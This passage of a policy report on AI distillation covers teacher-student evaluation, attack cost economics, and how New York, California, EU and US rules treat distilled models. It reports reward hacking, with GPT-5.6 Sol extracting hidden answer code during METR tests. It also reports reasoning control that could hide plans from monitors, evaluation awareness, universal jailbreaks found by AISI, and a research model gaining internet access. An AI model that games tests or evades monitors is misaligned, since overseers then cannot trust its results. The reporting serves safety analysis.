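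Refusals alone can produce a large difference in scores. On the 60-question test of practical knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as right. A student model that refuses more than its teacher could therefore score nearly 19 points lower even if it has just as much knowledge, and fine-tuning could later remove the refusals.

OpenAI reported that Sol, Terra and Luna all improved strongly on ExploitGym when they reasoned for longer. A small model that is allowed to reason for longer may therefore match a large one, so the fairest comparison is to spend the same amount of money on running each model.

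The teacher's result can also be unreliable, which would make any conclusion about the student based on it uncertain too. METR (2026), a non-profit research group that measures how well AI systems work on their own, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, and METR did not consider it a robust measurement. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR judged from other evidence, including information supplied by OpenAI, that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

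### Differences in behaviour

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI compares all three models on several tests of behaviour. The table gives OpenAI's figures for the percentage of satisfactory results. OpenAI made the tests deliberately difficult, so failures would be much rarer in normal use.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoided overwriting a user's data | 83 | 81 | 73 |
| Avoided overwriting and completed the task | 44 | 37 | 32 |
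| Avoided prohibited gore | 70.8 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Resisted malicious instructions in search results and tool outputs | 91.0 | 94.6 | 89.7 |
| Gave a safe answer to severe biological requests | 94.3 | 95.0 | 94.6 |

The models were almost equally safe when asked for dangerous help with biology, and Terra resisted malicious instructions better than Sol. But Luna overwrote data in 27% of cases, compared with 17% for Sol. A model that has less knowledge of dangerous subjects can still do more accidental damage, and companies are likely to use cheap models for large amounts of routine work.

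Sol was worse than Terra in at least one respect. OpenAI tested whether the models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. It prefers models that are bad at this, because a model that controls its reasoning well might also hide a plan from a monitor. Sol succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 (1.3% against 0.4% for reasoning of about 5,000 tokens), while Terra's success rate stayed as low as that of earlier models. Assuming that Terra matched Sol would therefore have overstated this risk for Terra.

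The models in these results may not be teacher and student. Distillation could also pass hidden traits from teacher to student, and tests of the teacher may have missed those traits. Apollo found that 16% of Sol's test answers contained reasoning about being in an alignment evaluation, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol either detected the evaluations less often or mentioned them less often. A student that didn't detect a test could behave worse than a teacher that did, even if both had the same underlying tendencies.

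### More attempts for the same money

A cheap model can be riskier than an expensive one even if it is worse at every task, because an attacker can afford to use it more often. Suppose a teacher succeeds at a harmful task 15% of the time and costs $10 per attempt, while its student succeeds 5% of the time and costs $2. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

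1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the price of one attempt with the teacher, the attacker can make five with the student. At a 5% success rate per attempt, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With larger budgets, the attacker is still more likely to succeed with the student than with the teacher.

| Budget | Teacher's attempts | Chance of success | Student's attempts | Chance of success |
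| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 1 | 15% | 5 | 23% |
| $30 | 3 | 39% | 15 | 54% |
| $100 | 10 | 80% | 50 | 92% |

The expected cost of a success is $67 with the teacher ($10 / 0.15) and $40 with the student ($2 / 0.05). At a fifth of the price, the student needs a success rate of about 3.2% per attempt for five attempts to match one by the teacher. At a quarter of the price, the ratio between GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, four attempts at 5% each would still give an 18.5% chance of at least one success.

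The assumption that attempts are independent favours the student. Suppose instead that the student has a 25% chance per attempt on one task in five and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is now only 15.3% (0.2 × (1 − 0.75⁵)), barely above the teacher's success rate on a single attempt, because further attempts do not help with tasks the student cannot do. A useful evaluation therefore has to repeat each task many times and report how successes are distributed across tasks as well as the average.

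The attacker must also recognise success. This is often easy in hacking, because an exploit either gives access or does not. In biology, finding out that a model's advice was wrong may take weeks of laboratory work, which costs much more than the tokens. Cheap attempts therefore matter more for cyberattacks than for biological attacks.

Monitoring can cancel the student's advantage. If the developer has a 20% chance of banning the attacker after each failed attempt, the student's chance of success over five attempts falls from 23% to 15.6%. But this protection depends on the attacker having only one account, and the campaigns to copy Claude used thousands. Bans also don't protect against misuse of an open-weight student, because attackers can run it without an account.

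A developer that gives a cheaper model weaker safeguards is therefore taking a risk, even if the model is less capable. Luna's weaker skills may justify OpenAI's decision to leave one layer of safeguards out of Luna, but success rates at equal cost would be better evidence than success rates per attempt. The smaller models' safeguards matter more because OpenAI lets ChatGPT and Codex users retry requests blocked by Sol's cyber safeguards on a less capable model. OpenAI allows this because Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones did, which also inconveniences legitimate users. The smaller models have their own monitoring, but the retries probably give them a riskier mix of requests.

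Developers also cannot assume that safeguards will hold. AISI tried to break the GPT-5.6 safeguards in several rounds, using inside information that real attackers would lack. In every round, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are methods that work across many prohibited requests. These often took only hours to develop. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected to find more.

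### Teachers that outsiders cannot test

The argument so far depends on somebody checking the teacher's results, which people outside the company often cannot do because some teachers, like DeepSeek-V4's specialists, are never released publicly. Suppose that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld over safety concerns, had taught GPT-6.1 Sol. If OpenAI was worried about Astra's abilities, Sol might be too weak to raise the same concern, but if it was worried about Astra's behaviour, Sol could have inherited the problem however weak it was. A customer who can test only Sol cannot tell which worry applies.

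Outside evaluators can reduce this problem if the company gives them access, but the company sets the terms. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a railfree version, the full text of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. In return, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public summary. METR discloses this at the top of the summary. An evaluator of an unreleased teacher would depend on the company even more, because there would be no public release on which others could repeat the tests.

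Access to private information can change an evaluator's conclusions. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

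METR based its guess on the model's limited ability, which is only a temporary protection because each new teacher is more capable than the last. A company that later distils a stronger teacher cannot rely on an assessment that an earlier model was too weak to cause a catastrophe. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

### Reviews before staff use and before release

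A model can cause harm before it is released. OpenAI's staff used Sol while testing continued, and the incident with the virtual machines happened during this internal use. OpenAI has since tightened its internal rules. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

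OpenAI also introduced two reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and one before it is released. The company supports its decisions with safety cases, which set out the evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Having both reviews improves on testing only before release, since a model that is never released can still go through the first review.

Whether the reviews cover distillation depends on what counts as staff use. A teacher can generate millions of training examples, or score a student's answers, while it is still a research model. If the first review happens only when employees start using the teacher for everyday work, its outputs may already have shaped a student that is being prepared for release to customers. A company could close this gap by requiring a separate review for the production of training data.

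Release reviewers could then examine how the two models are connected. They would need to know which models taught the student, whether those teachers had passed an earlier review, and which of their test results the developer wants to reuse. For each reused result, they could ask for a direct comparison of teacher and student on the relevant skill, with equal elicitation and spending. OpenAI already follows part of this approach in its reasoning about Terra and Luna, where it names the test that supports the inference. That reasoning would be easier to assess if the card also compared the three models' chances of success at the same cost.

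## How laws and governments treat distilled models

Most laws on advanced AI use a compute threshold to define which models they cover. A developer that trains a model with more computation than the threshold has extra duties, such as assessing severe risks and publishing a summary. Distillation makes this method less reliable, because a distilled model gets part of its ability from the computation used to train the larger model it learns from. New York's legislators wrote a clause to address this and then removed it. The US government has concentrated on stopping Chinese companies from copying American models, which is a separate issue from whether distilled models are safe.

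### What a compute threshold misses

Training compute is convenient for regulators because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which developers can estimate before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) nevertheless call it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". For a model that uses all its parameters for each token, they suggest estimating compute with the rule of thumb given earlier, six operations per parameter per training token.

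Training a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and the 10²⁶ that California and New York use. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴, which is 3% as much and below both thresholds. Training that student on another 50 billion tokens of the teacher's reasoning raises its total by just 0.25%, and DeepSeek's students learned to reason from less than a tenth of that much text.

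Epoch AI tentatively estimated that copying lets a company approach frontier ability with several times less computation. If the saving were threefold, this student would perform like an ordinary model trained with 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered some distilled models explicitly. The text as passed, archived by AGORA as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or "an artificial intelligence model produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

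The student model in the example would probably have qualified. It would cost about $6.1 million to train, and its teacher would cost about $202 million, assuming H100s at $3 per GPU hour running at half their peak speed. The clause applied no matter who owned the teacher, so it could also have covered a copy made by a rival.

A large developer could not deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also had to describe how it tested whether the model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased this risk. Since the more expensive distilled models counted as frontier models, developers would have had to consider what people might distil from a model before deploying it.

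The clause still had large gaps:

- The Act counted only the cost of the final training run. DeepSeek spent about $10,000 on creating the data for its R1 students, and the whole Athanor trial cost $11,800, so fine-tuning an existing open model on a teacher's text could easily cost less than $5 million.
- It defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that produces a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". That excluded students as large as their teachers, such as those that merge several specialists. It was also unclear whether on-policy distillation counted when it used the teacher's scores as rewards.
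- It covered only direct students of a model above 10²⁶ operations, and not students of those students.
- Only developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models had duties under the Act. A company whose only frontier models were $6.1 million students would have needed 17 of them to qualify.

Legislators later removed the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that they amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ threshold alone. It also drops the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models and the test of whether a model could help to create another. Cooley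 describes most of these changes as aligning the Act with California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The new definition does have one practical advantage over the old clause, because regulators can apply it without knowing how a developer made a model. Companies often do not publish that information, as with GPT-6.2 Sol.

### How California counts later training

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the operations counted toward its 10²⁶ threshold include those from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. New York's amended Act uses nearly the same words.

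The wording appears to make a student's count depend on how the developer built it. If the developer prunes a teacher and repairs the result by distillation, the student is a modified version of the teacher, so its count includes the teacher's pretraining. If the student starts from random parameters and learns only from the teacher's outputs, its count starts at zero, even if the student ends up just as capable.

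Both states' laws cover teacher models that are never released to the public. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must assess the catastrophic risks of using their frontier models internally, and send the state a summary every three months unless they arrange another schedule. But the public has no right to see these summaries. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others, so it can use a teacher internally to generate training data without publishing a report.

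California's legislators anticipated that the threshold might become inadequate. They wrote into SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that coverage. A company knows when it plans to distil, so it could easily tell that a distillation clause would cover it, but outsiders would find this hard to verify.

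### Synthetic data and modified models in the EU

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced and could pose systemic risks. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the count includes the computation used to generate private synthetic data, such as a teacher model's answers, even if the developer discards the data. But the guidelines exclude "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" and the computation used to generate public synthetic data.

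The teacher in the example would need 4 × 10²² operations to write 50 billion tokens of reasoning, at two operations per parameter per token. If the developer kept only a tenth of what the teacher wrote, ending up with the same amount of text would take ten times as many operations, but the student's total would still be only about 4 × 10²⁴.

White-box distillation could give a very different result, because calculating the teacher's probabilities for all 20 trillion tokens of the student's pretraining would alone take 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The guidelines do not mention this case, but their general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities. The table compares four ways of making the 30-billion-parameter student, assuming that the computation for the teacher's probabilities counts and that the developer keeps all the text the teacher writes.

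| Method | EU count | Above the EU's 10²⁵ | Above California's 10²⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, then private reasoning traces | 3.65 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Pretraining, then the same traces from a public dataset | 3.61 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Pretraining on the teacher's probabilities | 1.96 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Pruning the teacher, then distillation | over 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

These counts depend much more on the method than on the student model's ability. They also give developers an odd incentive to publish their synthetic data, because a developer that did so could leave out the compute used to generate it.

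A company that distils its own flagship may have another reason to treat the student as a high-risk model. The guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. They mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. On that reading, a student has the same legal status as its teacher. The student's status is less clear if it had its own large pretraining run, as Qwen3's small models did. Treating a family of models as one model could encourage a developer to rely on the teacher's test results instead of testing the student.

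A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model of fixed size, that means training on more than a third as many tokens. One model in the guidelines' examples was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its limit would be 6 trillion. Three passes over the dataset for DeepSeek's R1 students would come to about 13 billion tokens, or 0.2% of that limit. The original is the model whose parameters the company changes, so when a company fine-tunes an open model on Claude's answers, Claude's size and risks do not affect the limit.

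The EU can also cover such student models by designating them individually. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. A developer can contest the decision, but under the guidelines it cannot avoid the classification by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. Designation suits distilled models better than a compute threshold does, but someone must first notice the model and assess it.

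The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. The guidelines put the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises a leaked internal note. According to that summary, the Commission's priorities for the year include a review of the compute threshold, but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. A higher threshold would exempt more student models and make those criteria more important.

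### Perplexity as a yardstick

Regulators could also set limits based on a measurement of the finished model. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text:

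perplexity = exp(average cross-entropy per token)

Lower perplexity is better. In the worked example in the first section, if the teacher's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 match how often each token occurs, the teacher's perplexity is 2.23 and the student's is 2.43.

For a student model distilled during pretraining, perplexity would be a better regulatory measure than compute. Busbridge and colleagues measured their students by cross-entropy, which determines perplexity, so any gain from a better teacher would show up directly in a student's perplexity. A regulator would not need to know which model was the teacher or how much compute was used to train it.

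Perplexity is much less suitable for students trained on reasoning traces. DeepSeek's students became far better at solving problems, but that training does not aim to improve the prediction of ordinary text and could make it worse. On-policy distillation can also make it worse. In the earlier example of reverse KL, the student that concentrated on one good continuation has a perplexity of 3.9, and the student that spread its probability over all three continuations has a perplexity of 2.9. The second student therefore scores better on perplexity, even though it writes the bad continuation far more often.

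Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Distillation supports the first two objections. A company close to its limit could give a model new skills by training it on a specialist's reasoning, with little change in its perplexity. The company could also temporarily raise the softmax temperature, which worsens perplexity without changing which tokens the model prefers.

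A limit on perplexity might still restrain student models indirectly, by delaying the stronger teacher models they would be distilled from. To regulate the students directly, a regulator would need to test their capabilities.

### US measures against copying

The US government's main actions on distillation began within days of each other in April 2026. The Next Web reports that members of the House of Representatives introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill would require the government to assess attempts to extract American models, publish a list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them. After a committee vote, both houses of Congress must still pass a bill before the president can sign it. In July, Sokhansanj still described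 the sanctions as a proposal.

Toner testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day of the committee vote, at a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. Toner said that distillation gives Chinese companies some benefit but is probably not the main reason they can keep up. It cannot copy a whole model, and other threats to American companies' secrets may be at least as serious. In 2023, for instance, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology.

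On 23 April, the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of government departments. It described campaigns that use proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract the abilities of American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Kratsios, who signed it, blamed entities "principally based in China", AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports. The memorandum also acknowledged that the copies lack the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

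The memorandum focuses more on helping developers than on punishing copiers. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the government will encourage developers to share more information, help them detect extraction and work with them on ways to hold copiers accountable. The accusation against Moonshot in July and the security agencies' advisory in September put more pressure on named companies, but neither imposes a penalty.

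In China, the Fudan University commentary rejected the charge of theft, and a Moonshot employee mocked it. On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict the deployment of some models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licences for open-source exports. If the final version keeps these exceptions, foreigners will still be able to use Chinese open-weight models, including any distilled from American ones.

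### Whether copying breaks existing law

Elon Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Sokhansanj cites this testimony as evidence that the practice is common, and argues that most kinds of intellectual property law do not forbid it. An AI system cannot be an author under copyright law, so its answers usually have no copyright to infringe. Training on a model's answers also does not in itself copy a patented method.

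Trade secret claims are a closer case. A company must make reasonable efforts to keep a trade secret, but AI companies give their models' ordinary answers to anyone with an account. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, an appeals court did let a company sue over the mass collection of insurance quotes that were individually public, but the quotes came from a proprietary database and the case also involved copied software code. Companies do keep hidden reasoning secret, as Sokhansanj accepts, so the campaign that OpenAI reported in September would support a stronger trade secret claim than the earlier ones.

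The best legal argument against a copier may concern how they gained access to the model, rather than their use of its answers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, breaking a website's terms of service has generally not been enough to violate the act. However, a copier might violate it by returning under a false identity after a ban or using a proxy to get round a block. Resellers that replace banned accounts would be an obvious target. A prosecutor could make this case without settling whether distillation is theft, but would still have difficulty enforcing a judgment against a company in China.

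### Objections to broad rules

A broad ban would also affect people who have done nothing deceptive. Toner points out that academics commonly distil commercial models for research, and that AI companies largely accept this if the result does not compete with them. Stricter detection would probably block some of these academics along with deceptive users. It could also make American models less convenient for paying customers, and so less competitive.

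Open-weight developers could lose more. Sokhansanj warns that treating a model's answers as its owner's property would give frontier companies control over text they did not write. Those companies built their models on published research, open-source software and other people's writing, but such a right would let them stop others from learning from them. It would also be hard to apply to datasets that have been shared several times. The traces that Athanor's agents used were public, and a small developer who downloaded them could be liable for a copying campaign they knew nothing about.

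Supporters of stronger measures can reply that such rules need not affect ordinary research. Kratsios has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, and the measures announced in April are aimed at foreign campaigns. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that those measures are too weak for the scale of the problem. It calls for specific ways to hold copiers accountable and for policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Chip controls would limit the reinforcement learning a company could do after collecting a teacher model's text, though they would not stop it from collecting the text. They would also avoid the need to decide who owns a model's answers.

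Sokhansanj proposes a narrower alternative, in which companies would get antitrust protection for sharing information about suspicious accounts and prosecutors would pursue fraud. An existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information might already provide some of that protection, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Sokhansanj also wants Congress to wait for a government study of whether distillation improves dangerous skills or removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help. The results would be useful beyond foreign policy, because a student model made with the teacher owner's permission can have the same dangerous skills as one made without it.

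Toner also warns companies against using fear of copying to justify general secrecy. Someone copying a model can learn from its reasoning traces, but would gain little from its safety test results, a description of its intended behavior, or the argument that its safeguards are adequate. Companies can publish most of this information and show the more sensitive parts to the government or to auditors under non-disclosure agreements.
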